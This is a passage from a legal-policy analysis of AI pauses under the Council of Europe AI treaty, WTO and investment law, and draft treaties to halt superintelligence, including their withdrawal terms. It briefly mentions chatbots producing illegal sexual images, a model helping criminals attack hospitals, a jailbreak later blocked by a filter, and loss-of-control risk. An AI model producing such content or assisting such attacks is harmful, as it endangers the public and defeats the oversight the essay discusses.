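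The clause also covers other parties to the extent that EU rules bind them. This matters to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have signed the treaty and take part in the EU's internal market. The more of the AI Act they adopt, the less freedom they will have in their relations with the EU. Britain, Canada and Japan would face no such limit, nor would Bosnia and Herzegovina while it remains outside the internal market.

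### Protection for national discretion, or too little to matter

One can read the treaty as a defence of national discretion. Almost all of the text rests on the assumption that each party is best placed to make its own regulatory choices. Parties decide which uses are unacceptable, how to regulate companies and whether to suspend anything. A government could ratify the treaty without giving up any of its power to pause AI, though EU member states have already transferred much of that power by other means.

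But states had most of this discretion before the treaty. Malaysia and Indonesia have not signed it, and they blocked Grok within days. Italy stopped ChatGPT more than a year before the treaty opened for signature. If the treaty had been in force in both cases, it would have given these governments no additional power and would not have obliged any other government to follow them. A state that lacked the legal authority or the technical means to stop a chatbot would still lack it after the treaty took effect.

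The critics are therefore right about the first days of a crisis, but the treaty could be of some use before one. A government that takes Article 16 seriously has to ask which uses of AI it would suspend, and may then notice that no minister has the power to suspend them. Perez's survey suggests that many governments would find this gap. The treaty does not force them to close it, and a reluctant government could treat the exercise as a formality.

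The treaty could also help a government defend a suspension in court. A company challenging the suspension will often argue that it was disproportionate. The government could reply that an international treaty lists moratoria as a legitimate response, and that officials had looked for milder measures and scheduled a review, as the drafters recommend. This would support a well-prepared case, but the order would still need a basis in national law.

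Early warning is a less certain benefit. Article 25 requires parties to exchange relevant information about AI risks "as appropriate", including risks that arise in research. A party that learned of a dangerous model could alert the others this way, but the treaty sets no deadline and creates no emergency channel. A government could also use the national security exemption to withhold a warning that came from its intelligence services.

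The treaty would help the leading AI powers even less with a training pause. The United States has not ratified it, China has not signed it, and it does not cover most training, so neither country could rely on it for assurance that the other had stopped. The parties could add separate agreements, since the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. A protocol requiring governments to notify one another within hours of suspending a model would fit this structure and leave the decision to suspend with each state.

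## Trade and investment rules applied to a national moratorium

The Council of Europe treaty leaves trade agreements in place, so a government that suspends a foreign chatbot may have to defend the suspension in a trade dispute with the developer's home country. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has never ruled on a pause of AI, but in 2006 one of its panels ruled on the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified crops, which the United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged. Companies can also bring their own claims under investment treaties, as the oil company Rockhopper did after Italy banned drilling near its coast.

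### Europe's unofficial moratorium on modified crops

Under EU law in the 1990s, companies applied for approval to sell genetically modified crops, and regulators assessed the risks before deciding. Late in the decade the approvals stopped, although no law or published decision ordered a halt. The WTO's case summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, attributes the halt to the actions and omissions of five member states, the European Commission, or both. The governments involved wanted stricter rules, including on labelling and traceability, before any new crop reached the market.

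Several member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Greece, also used a safeguard procedure in EU law to ban individual crops that the EU had already approved.

The three exporting countries complained in May 2003 about the general halt, the delays to particular products and the national bans. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a note for the UN's trade and development body, report that the United States was also concerned about Europe's example, which it thought had contributed to restrictions in developing countries. A state that pauses AI early could attract a complaint for the same reason, since the developer's home country may worry more about other states copying the pause than about lost sales in one market.

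The EU denied that any moratorium existed. The panel found that one was in effect from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the case record of the Office of the United States Trade Representative.

### Why the panel found "undue delay"

The panel applied the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement), which requires regulators to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel took this to mean without an unjustifiable loss of time. It gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length, so a regulator may take as long as it reasonably needs to establish with adequate confidence whether a product meets the requirements. The panel did not consider undue delay proven for one genetically modified potato that had waited more than seven years, but it did find undue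 delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined.

The panel considered two possible justifications for the general halt. The first was that the existing approval law was inadequate and a stricter one was coming. The panel answered that rules the EU had not yet adopted were not EU requirements, and that the EU could have attached similar conditions to its approvals in the meantime. The second was that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that regulators could be cautious, but held that incomplete science did not prevent them from deciding on an application, and that caution without limits would "swallow the discipline".

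The panel found only a narrow breach. It treated the halt as a decision about procedure rather than a health measure, so the EU did not have to base the halt on a risk assessment, and the panel rejected the other claims against it. *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, from the advocacy group Oakland Institute, concludes that a moratorium on modified crops may still be lawful in some circumstances. That is a fair reading, but the ruling gives governments little guidance on which circumstances qualify.

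### Why the national bans failed

The panel considered the national bans to be health measures, so they needed a risk assessment. It accepted only the EU's own risk assessments, which had reached favourable conclusions about the crops, and found that none of the governments' other studies qualified. A government could rely on scientists who disagreed with the mainstream only if their views formed part of the same risk assessment.

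The EU also relied on Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which allows provisional measures on four conditions:

- the scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the state acts on the relevant information it has;
- it seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

The bans failed on the first condition. The panel reasoned that the evidence was sufficient because EU regulators had been able to assess the risks, even if a particular government found the assessment too imprecise. Oliva and Zarrilli warn that, under this reasoning, one WTO member's risk assessment might prevent all the others from acting provisionally. They add that the WTO's Appellate Body seemed more lenient in an earlier dispute over hormone-treated beef.

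The EU's remaining arguments came from outside trade law. It invoked the precautionary principle, under which a state may act against a serious danger before the science is certain, and the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on modified organisms. In the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel declined to decide whether the principle was part of general international law. It also held that it did not have to take the Protocol into account, because some WTO members, including the complainants, were not parties to it.

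An AI treaty would face the same difficulty. If Canada ratified the Council of Europe treaty and cited its moratorium clause, a WTO panel that followed this reasoning would not have to consider the treaty when interpreting trade rules, as long as most WTO members had not joined it.

### What the ruling changed

The EU did not appeal. It had resumed approvals during the case, so the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium. The national bans were harder to remove. On 18 December 2006, four weeks after the WTO adopted the report, EU governments voted by a large majority to let Austria keep its ban on two kinds of modified maize. Only the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Sweden supported the Commission's proposal to end it.

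The complainants first agreed that the EU should comply by November 2007, then repeatedly extended the deadline. Canada and Argentina extended theirs to March 2009 and eventually settled in return for regular talks. In January 2008, the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but the following month it and the EU agreed to suspend arbitration over the request. The Office of the US Trade Representative still lists the case as pending.

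The exporting countries won a ruling, but it did not get them the open market they wanted. European approvals stayed slow. Genetic Literacy Project's *Does EU’s delay in approving GMO imports constitute ‘maladministration?’* (2016) quotes the European Ombudsman's finding that the Commission repeatedly missed its legal deadlines for import applications between 2012 and 2014. In 2015 the EU changed its law to let member states ban the growing of genetically modified crops on grounds such as land use or economic effects.

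### Which parts apply to AI

Two WTO agreements would apply to AI. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers mandatory requirements for goods, such as a car or a medical device that contains AI. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, including those a company supplies over the internet from abroad. WTO members have never agreed whether downloaded software is a good or a service, so the status of a downloaded model would also be uncertain. The SPS Agreement would not govern a chatbot, because it covers risks such as pests, diseases and contaminants in food.

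Neither agreement contains the strict duty to base a measure on a risk assessment, so the main reason the crop bans failed would not apply here. The EU's own favourable assessments would still be a problem for it, though a smaller one. If Austria banned an app after the European Commission's AI Office had found it safe, a complainant would cite that finding against the EU as strong evidence that the ban was unnecessary, but the finding alone would not decide the case.

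The reasoning on delay applies more easily to AI. The TBT Agreement requires authorities to check products as quickly as possible, and GATS requires a decision within a reasonable time if a state has opened the sector and requires approval. A government that made developers seek approval and then didn't act on their applications would repeat Europe's mistake in the crop case. It would do better to announce the pause openly, explain the danger and state the conditions for ending the pause. An open ban in the crop case would have needed a risk assessment, but the rules that cover AI don't require one.

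A state's obligations under GATS depend largely on its own list of commitments. Every member must treat services from different WTO members equally, apart from listed exemptions. But it must open its market to foreign suppliers, and treat them as well as domestic ones, only in the sectors it has listed and on the terms it has set. Many wealthy states have listed computer and data-processing services, and an American developer would argue that a chatbot is one of these.

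Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 about American laws against remote betting. The Appellate Body held in 2005 that the United States had committed to open this sector, and that a complete ban broke the commitment because it amounted to a quota of zero. A country that banned all general-purpose chatbots could face the same argument. An order against one chatbot that had failed a safety requirement would be easier to defend, because it resembles a quality standard more than a quota.

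### The tests for discrimination and necessity

Trade law compares how a state treats similar products from different countries. Suppose a government suspended Claude Fable 5 because it could find flaws in software, but left Kimi K2.7 online even though it had matched Fable in Anthropic's tests. The United States could complain that the government had favoured a Chinese service over a similar American one. The government would have to show a real difference between them, such as stronger hacking abilities that Fable's safeguards hold back.

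If a country has no frontier developer, its moratorium will suspend only foreign frontier models, but this alone does not prove discrimination. In the crop case, Argentina complained that its modified crops had to wait for approval while conventional ones could be sold freely. The panel rejected this complaint because Argentina had not shown that the crops were treated differently because of their foreign origin rather than perceived differences in safety. A later panel might not follow this reasoning, since panels usually decide first whether the two groups of products are alike.

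The necessity test is whether a less restrictive measure would have worked as well. Under the TBT Agreement, a requirement may not restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security, and the complainant must prove a violation. Under GATS, necessity matters mainly when a state has broken a commitment and relies on an exception. The state must then prove that its measure was necessary, although the complainant must name a less restrictive alternative.

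Panels weigh how important the objective is, how much the measure contributes to it and how severely the measure restricts trade. They then compare the measure with alternatives that the state could reasonably use and that would provide the same level of protection.

Whether a suspension is necessary could change within weeks. If a chatbot is helping criminals attack hospitals, the government may have no alternative on the first night to switching it off. If the developer later installs a filter that reliably blocks such requests, as Anthropic did for one jailbreak in June 2026, the government will find it much harder to show that the suspension is still necessary. Regular review is therefore useful legally as well as practically.

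The TBT Agreement normally requires states to notify other members of a new technical requirement in advance and consider their comments. If an urgent problem of safety, health or national security arises, a state may act first and notify them immediately afterwards.

### The general exceptions

A measure that breaks a trade commitment can still be lawful. The general exceptions for goods allow measures necessary to protect public morals or human life and health. GATS has similar exceptions, as well as exceptions for public order and for enforcing laws on matters such as privacy and safety. The public order exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

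These exceptions would cover many of governments' reasons for stopping a chatbot. Malaysia and Indonesia could have defended their blocks on Grok as protecting public morals, since the service was producing illegal sexual images. A government that stopped a model to prevent it from helping to disable hospitals could cite the protection of human life. A general fear that AI is advancing too fast would be harder to justify under either exception.

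The state also may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries in the same situation, or use safety as a disguise for protectionism. The United States had difficulty meeting this requirement in the gambling case. The Appellate Body accepted that its laws were necessary to protect public morals, but another American law appeared to allow domestic companies to take remote bets on horse races. A government that suspended foreign chatbots but let a favored domestic company keep a similar one online would have the same problem.

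### The security exception after *Russia – Transit*

WTO agreements also contain a security exception. A state may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed situations. The most relevant one for AI is "war or other emergency in international relations".

A WTO panel first interpreted the security exception in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. From January 2016, Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction once a state had invoked its security. The panel rejected this argument in its report, WTO's *Russia* (2019). It decided for itself whether an emergency in international relations existed, and found that the conflict between the two countries was one.

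The WTO panel on Russia's transit restrictions left most of the other questions to Russia. Under its ruling, a state may define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith. Its measures need only meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for those interests, according to the ruling as quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019). Russia passed this test and won. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, a study of the ruling, finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questions whether they were plausible as security measures at all. If that criticism is right, the panel's test is very lenient.

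The study also says it is an open question whether panels would be stricter with a state whose situation is less like a war. The panel did say such a state would have to describe its security interests more specifically. In 2022, other panels rejected the United States' use of the exception for its steel and aluminium tariffs, because the tensions it cited were not serious enough to be an emergency in international relations.

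The security exception fits some AI dangers much better than others. A government could plausibly invoke it to suspend a model that a hostile state was using against the country's power grid during a conflict. If ordinary criminals were using the model, the danger might be just as great but have nothing to do with international relations, and the government would do better to rely on the general exceptions.

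Some newer agreements give states more freedom. The security exception in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada) does not limit its use to listed situations, so Canada could invoke security against the United States more easily under that agreement than at the WTO.

### Clauses that protect source code

Article 19.16 of USMCA also bars a party from requiring access to software's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software in its territory. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, compares this to a trade agreement that would stop Canada's health ministry from inspecting drug factories, and objects that the rule has no general exception for routine oversight.

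The comparison is somewhat too strong, because the article lets a regulator demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. A Canadian regulator that suspected a particular chatbot could therefore ask to see its code, but could not require every foreign developer to hand over code before selling anything.

None of this prevents a pause, because a government can order a service to shut down without seeing its code. The clause matters more when regulators are looking for a danger or deciding whether the developer has removed it. If Canada required inspectors to read a suspended chatbot's code before the service could return, the developer might call this a forbidden condition of sale. Canada would reply that it was conducting a specific investigation.

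It is also unclear whether such clauses cover a model's weights, which are produced by training rather than written by programmers. Inspectors could learn more about many dangers by prompting the model than by reading the code around it.

Exceptions to source-code clauses differ between trade agreements and sometimes leave unclear who may inspect the code. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) discusses this problem for Britain, where checks before sale may involve various private bodies as well as regulators. One of its two proposals is to remove the clauses and protect developers by amending trade-secret rules.

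Such clauses appear to influence laws before any dispute arises. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, internal Commission documents show that a digital trade agreement led the EU to restrict access to source code in its AI rules. Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, obtained the documents through a freedom of information request. This effect is easy to miss because a power that drafters leave out of a law never leads to a trade dispute.

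The rules in North America may change. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) reports that the United States declined to renew the USMCA in its current form, but that its digital chapter still applies.

### The US agreement with Malaysia

In 2025 the United States began to negotiate a new kind of trade agreement, in which it sets a country's tariff rate in return for commitments. Malaysia signed one in October 2025, the *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which provides that Malaysia "shall not impose quantitative restrictions" on American goods except in accordance with the WTO's main agreement on goods. Malaysia could therefore still rely on the WTO's exceptions to ban imports of a dangerous AI device.

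USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes "comprehensive commitments on digital trade, services, and investment", including a promise not to impose digital services taxes. This promise protects American technology companies from those taxes, but it doesn't guarantee that their products will stay online when they are dangerous.

Malaysia blocked Grok less than three months after signing the agreement, and the United States does not appear to have complained under it. This single case is a weak test because the block was short and few governments would have wanted to defend what Grok was producing. The United States might react differently if Malaysia suspended a leading American model for months over a disputed security risk.

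The agreement could still make Malaysian ministers hesitate, because it also sets the US tariff on Malaysian exports. A dispute over a chatbot could therefore affect manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

### Rockhopper's claim against Italy

Trade agreements mostly leave complaints to governments, but investment treaties often let a foreign company sue a state directly before arbitrators, who can award the company money. The case of Rockhopper, a British oil and gas company, shows how this can work when a state halts an industry.

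Rockhopper owned the rights to Ombrina Mare, an oilfield off Italy's Adriatic coast. At the end of 2015, Italy banned new oil and gas projects close to its shores and then refused Rockhopper permission to produce oil from the field. Rockhopper brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in the energy sector. Italy had left the treaty in January 2016, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves.

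Rockhopper sought its expected profits as well as the money it had spent. In August 2022, the arbitrators held that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the company's investment and awarded it €190 million plus interest, according to Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy*. They considered that the company already had a right to the production permit when Italy refused it. They did not order Italy to allow the drilling.

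Italy applied to have the award annulled, and on 2 June 2025 a committee at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, unanimously annulled it (*Decision on Annulment*, 2025). The tribunal had not been properly constituted because one of the arbitrators, Charles Poncet, had failed to make a disclosure. The committee did not decide that Italy had been right about the oilfield.

IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) reports that Rockhopper then brought a new claim over the same restrictions. Ten years after the ban, neither side knows what it will cost Italy. Rockhopper will also receive €31 million from an insurance policy it took out in October 2024 against the risk of annulment.

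### What this means for data centre investors

Most investment treaties cover assets of almost every kind, so a foreign company that owned a data centre could have a claim if its home country had such a treaty with the host state. The United States and Malaysia have no bilateral investment treaty, but an American company might invest through a subsidiary in a country that has one with Malaysia. A developer that only sells a chatbot from abroad would find it harder to show that it had an investment in the country. The Energy Charter Treaty is narrower than most and might protect a power station built to supply a data centre, but would not protect the data centre as such.

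If a company spent €5 billion on a data centre for training AI and the host state then banned large training runs for six months, the company would still own the building and the processors, and could rent them out to run existing models or for scientific work. Arbitrators generally find expropriation only if a measure destroys most of an investment's value or takes away the owner's control. A six-month ban would probably do neither. A ban without an end date would be riskier for the state, especially if the processors became outdated while they stood idle.

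The company could also claim that the state had treated it unfairly. Its case would be much stronger if a minister had promised in writing that it could train models there for 15 years. Rockhopper won its first award partly because the arbitrators thought it already had a right to its permit. A state that wants to keep the option of a training pause should therefore write that option into the permits and tax agreements it offers to data centre investors. Such a clause is easy to add before construction begins, but a company that has already spent billions will want something in return for accepting it.

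Many recent investment treaties provide that non-discriminatory measures to protect public welfare are not normally expropriation, which would help a state defend a moratorium. Older treaties often lack this rule. A state might also plead necessity under general international law, but the conditions for that defence are strict.

### Legality

A short suspension of a chatbot would probably survive a WTO case if the government had evidence of serious danger, treated similar services alike and reviewed the order regularly. The government's position would be weaker if all its evidence were secret, because an intelligence service that knows a model is dangerous may still refuse to show a panel how it knows.

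Training pauses raise fewer trade questions, because a state that stops its own developers from training a model does not block imports. But a state that had opened its computer services to foreign investors could face a complaint if the rule fell mainly on foreign companies, for example by limiting training in foreign-owned data centres and exempting domestic ones.

### Delay

The WTO crop case took more than three years from the first complaint to the published report. The panel once expected to finish by March 2005, but it needed time to consult scientists, and the parties also asked for more time. The EU did not have to suspend any measure while the panel worked, because WTO panels cannot issue emergency orders. Every national AI pause so far, apart from Italy's order against DeepSeek, would have ended long before such a ruling.

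Even the final ruling may not take effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A losing state can still appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did after the steel rulings. Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals between themselves.

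Companies usually cannot avoid these delays by suing in a national court, because American and EU courts do not normally let them rely directly on WTO agreements. Companies can still challenge a pause under domestic law.

### Compensation

The WTO does not award damages to companies. A state that loses a case must change its measure, but it generally does not have to pay for the years in which the measure was in force. If it has already lifted the pause, it may have nothing left to change.

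Investment arbitration carries a greater financial risk, because an award can cover past losses and expected profits. Insurance of the kind Rockhopper bought also makes it easier for companies to pursue long cases. The threat of a claim might deter a poor country with one very large data centre from pausing training, even if the country would probably win. Rich states could more easily accept the risk of having to pay.

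### Retaliation

A country that wins a WTO case may ask to retaliate if the other side does not comply, but normally only up to the value of the trade it has lost. In 2013, ten years after its complaint about gambling, Antigua received permission to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. It appears never to have used that permission. In the crop case, the arbitrators never set an amount.

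A powerful country can retaliate much sooner if it ignores these limits. In August 2025, President Trump threatened additional tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory, without waiting for a panel to decide whether those rules were unlawful. A state that depends on American processors could lose access to them within weeks of suspending an American model, and a WTO ruling in its favour several years later would do little to repair the damage.

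## Draft treaties to halt advanced AI and how a state could leave them

A pause on AI might accidentally breach trade and investment agreements that states signed for unrelated reasons. Some researchers, however, have drafted treaties specifically to halt AI development. Governments have adopted none of them, but two proposals from 2025 are detailed enough to show what a state would give up. Under either one, a government could still pause AI early but would find it harder to resume development, so the terms for leaving matter much more than they do in the Council of Europe's treaty.

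### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The more detailed proposal came from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with commentary and describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

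Article I forbids each party from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence and requires it to prevent everyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build such a system, so parties must also stop activities that "materially advance" towards it. The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the party claims a more modest aim.

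The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff of experts who would apply the rules.

The limits count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform during training.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Developers need no approval |
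| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Parties must ban the run, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |
| More than 10²³ on further training of an existing model | Parties must ban the run, with the same exceptions |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban starts below the amount of computation used to train models already public in early 2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

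A limit on computing would constrain AI development less if training became more efficient. Each year, developers have needed about a third as many operations as the year before to reach a given level of ability. Article VIII therefore also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips.

The draft does much less about existing models that could do AI research themselves. According to its commentary, models in August 2025 did not obviously have that ability, though Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, has since worried about such models. A state that wanted to stop such a model once it was in use would depend mainly on its national powers.

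### Supervised chips and states outside the agreement

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. With that many chips, a developer would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore complete a run that needs approval, but would struggle to complete a forbidden one.

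Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Inspectors would monitor the facilities in person, with cameras, and by measuring power use. If the technical body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off, which could halt ordinary chatbots as well as training. The technical body would also coordinate monitoring of chip factories, and the Executive Council could cap annual chip production to prevent any party from stockpiling chips for a sudden exit.

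States outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from its members, though they could rent supervised chips in member states. If there were credible evidence that any state, including one outside the agreement, was building superintelligence or was about to, a party could take "Protective Actions" by sabotaging the project, seizing the chips or destroying them by military force. Except in emergencies, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. The other parties would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

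That promise binds only the members, so a state that never joined could still call an attack on it illegal. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one.

### What a party could decide for itself

The draft does not prevent a party from halting AI development earlier, or restricting it more strictly, than the draft requires. A government could ban all domestic AI training or take every chatbot offline, because the agreement makes no commitments to developers and does not oblige states to keep any service available. The draft has no clause expressly protecting stricter measures, as Article 22 of the Council of Europe's treaty does, but such a clause would add little.

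A party would need outside approval for a pause only if it involved the hardware. A party may switch off its chips on its own, but it may destroy them only under supervision and must normally give 14 days' notice before moving them. The limits on training could also delay repairs to a paused model. For example, Anthropic trained a new classifier before Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026. If a similar repair took more than 10²² operations, the developer would first need American and Chinese approval.

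The technical body may order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities in a permitted training run, and it can extend the order to a whole class of runs. The United States and China could veto the order, but a party such as France or India would have to comply.

Even the United States and China would not be fully protected. Chinese inspectors could block a medium-sized run in California by refusing to approve it, and American inspectors could do the same in Shanghai. The head of the technical body may also lower the computing limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts thirty days without the council's approval, and it is unclear from the text whether a veto could end it sooner.

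*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the great powers less protection. It proposes a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which decides most matters by majority. The council's agency could also order training runs to pause, and the United States could be outvoted on the rules the agency applies. Washington and Beijing would probably find the version with vetoes easier to accept, but the vetoes weaken enforcement. Under that version, an inspection of a suspected secret site needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and, as a last resort, on Protective Actions, which need no vote.

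A party may not end a pause alone, except by lifting restrictions it chose to add. If the technical body has paused a training run, the developer must wait until that body considers it safe to continue. Runs above the limits stay illegal until the limits are raised, which either the United States or China can block. The other members have even less influence, because amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them.

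The agreement has no end date, and its articles contain no test for when to lift the restrictions. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest when that might happen, for example after researchers have had years of success in solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must send its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would be legally free to train large models but would lack the hardware to train them, or to run large existing ones, at home. It would remain exposed to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in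 earlier treaties.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let training continue until testers found a reason to stop it. The proposal is a list of recommended provisions, not a complete legal text. Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit.

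National AI safety institutes would first set a computing threshold. The list does not specify the number, and the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Developers would have to let models above the threshold be tested at intervals during training, and the testers could examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from misuse or loss of human control, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused.

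The paper's abstract describes the institutes as having authority to pause development, but its provisions leave "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement with states. The institutes' finding would trigger the pause, and the developer's own government would have to order it. Perez found that in many countries the law gives the government no power over training. Those governments would have to change their laws before they could order a pause.

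The provisions do not explain how the institutes would reach a joint decision. Suppose the American institute approved an American developer's model and the British one found it too dangerous. The American institute would probably know more about the model. Scholefield and colleagues expect some tests to require security clearances and a level of access that only the institute in the developer's country can obtain, and they conclude that institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results. That would save work, but every other country would then depend on the institute with the most reason to protect the developer.

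The standard of proof also has a gap. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but states must pause development only if the institutes determine that it does pose one. The UK's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so an honest tester may often be unable to reach either conclusion.

A government could still act before the institutes did. The treaty's pause applies to development, so national law would still govern whether people may use a finished model. A duty to recognise foreign test results might reduce this freedom if the final text also required states to admit every model that had passed, because states could then not require more than the treaty's minimum standard.

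The treaty could also oblige an unwilling government to stop its own developers, even on a military project, since the treaty would ideally cover those too. But the list sets no penalty for refusing and no rules for resuming a paused project. Presumably the project could continue once the institutes changed their finding, and a government that resumed it earlier would break the treaty. The list also has no withdrawal clause, so a government that wanted to leave would have to rely on the general law of treaties.

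### Leaving without a withdrawal clause

The main rules on leaving a treaty are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, discusses three of the convention's articles in a July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

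Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice. A state leaving the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would argue that security treaties usually allow exit. The other parties would reply that no state would agree to halt dangerous AI development if any party were free to resume it.

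Under Article 62, a state may rely on a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Finke thinks the most likely case is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That argument would be weak under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, because much of its text is about outside states and the parties would plainly have foreseen the danger. It might work better under a short treaty that didn't mention them.

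A serious breach by another party gives a state a stronger case. Article 60 lets any party suspend a multilateral treaty for itself if another party's breach radically changes the position of all. Secret training by one member of a joint halt would probably qualify, if the others could prove it.

Necessity is a separate defence in customary law. It excuses a breach for as long as the emergency lasts but does not end the treaty. Under conditions the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed or of the international community. A state cannot use the defence if it contributed to the emergency or if the treaty rules the defence out.

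Hungary invoked both necessity and changed circumstances after it stopped work in 1989 on a Danube dam it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in 1997. The court accepted that protecting the environment was an essential interest, but found the danger neither certain nor imminent enough. It also held that neither the political changes of the time nor new environmental knowledge had radically transformed Hungary's obligations.

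A government that relied on long-term AI forecasts would face the same difficulty, because experts disagree about them. Necessity is a stronger defence for an emergency pause than for breaking a joint halt. If a government broke a trade commitment to block a chatbot that was helping criminals disable hospitals, it could point to an existing peril. A government that broke a joint halt to resume training would have to show that only a more powerful model could save it, and the other parties would answer that the training endangered them.

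### Withdrawal clauses in earlier treaties

Because these general rules are restrictive, most security treaties include a withdrawal clause. Finke surveys agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies when the whole treaty should end once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set rules for how a single state may leave before then.

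| Treaty | Notice a state must give | States that have used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | None |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | One year, after the first four years | None |
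| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months | None |

(Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of that treaty says three.)

One state's departure can end an agreement for everyone. Under the naval treaty's terms, Japan's notice in 1934 terminated it for all five powers at the end of 1936. States can also stop complying without leaving. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and accused the United States of violating it.

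### The American and North Korean exits

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's missiles. It resembled a halt to AI because it made two rivals give up a technology that might have given either an advantage. Each could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft uses.

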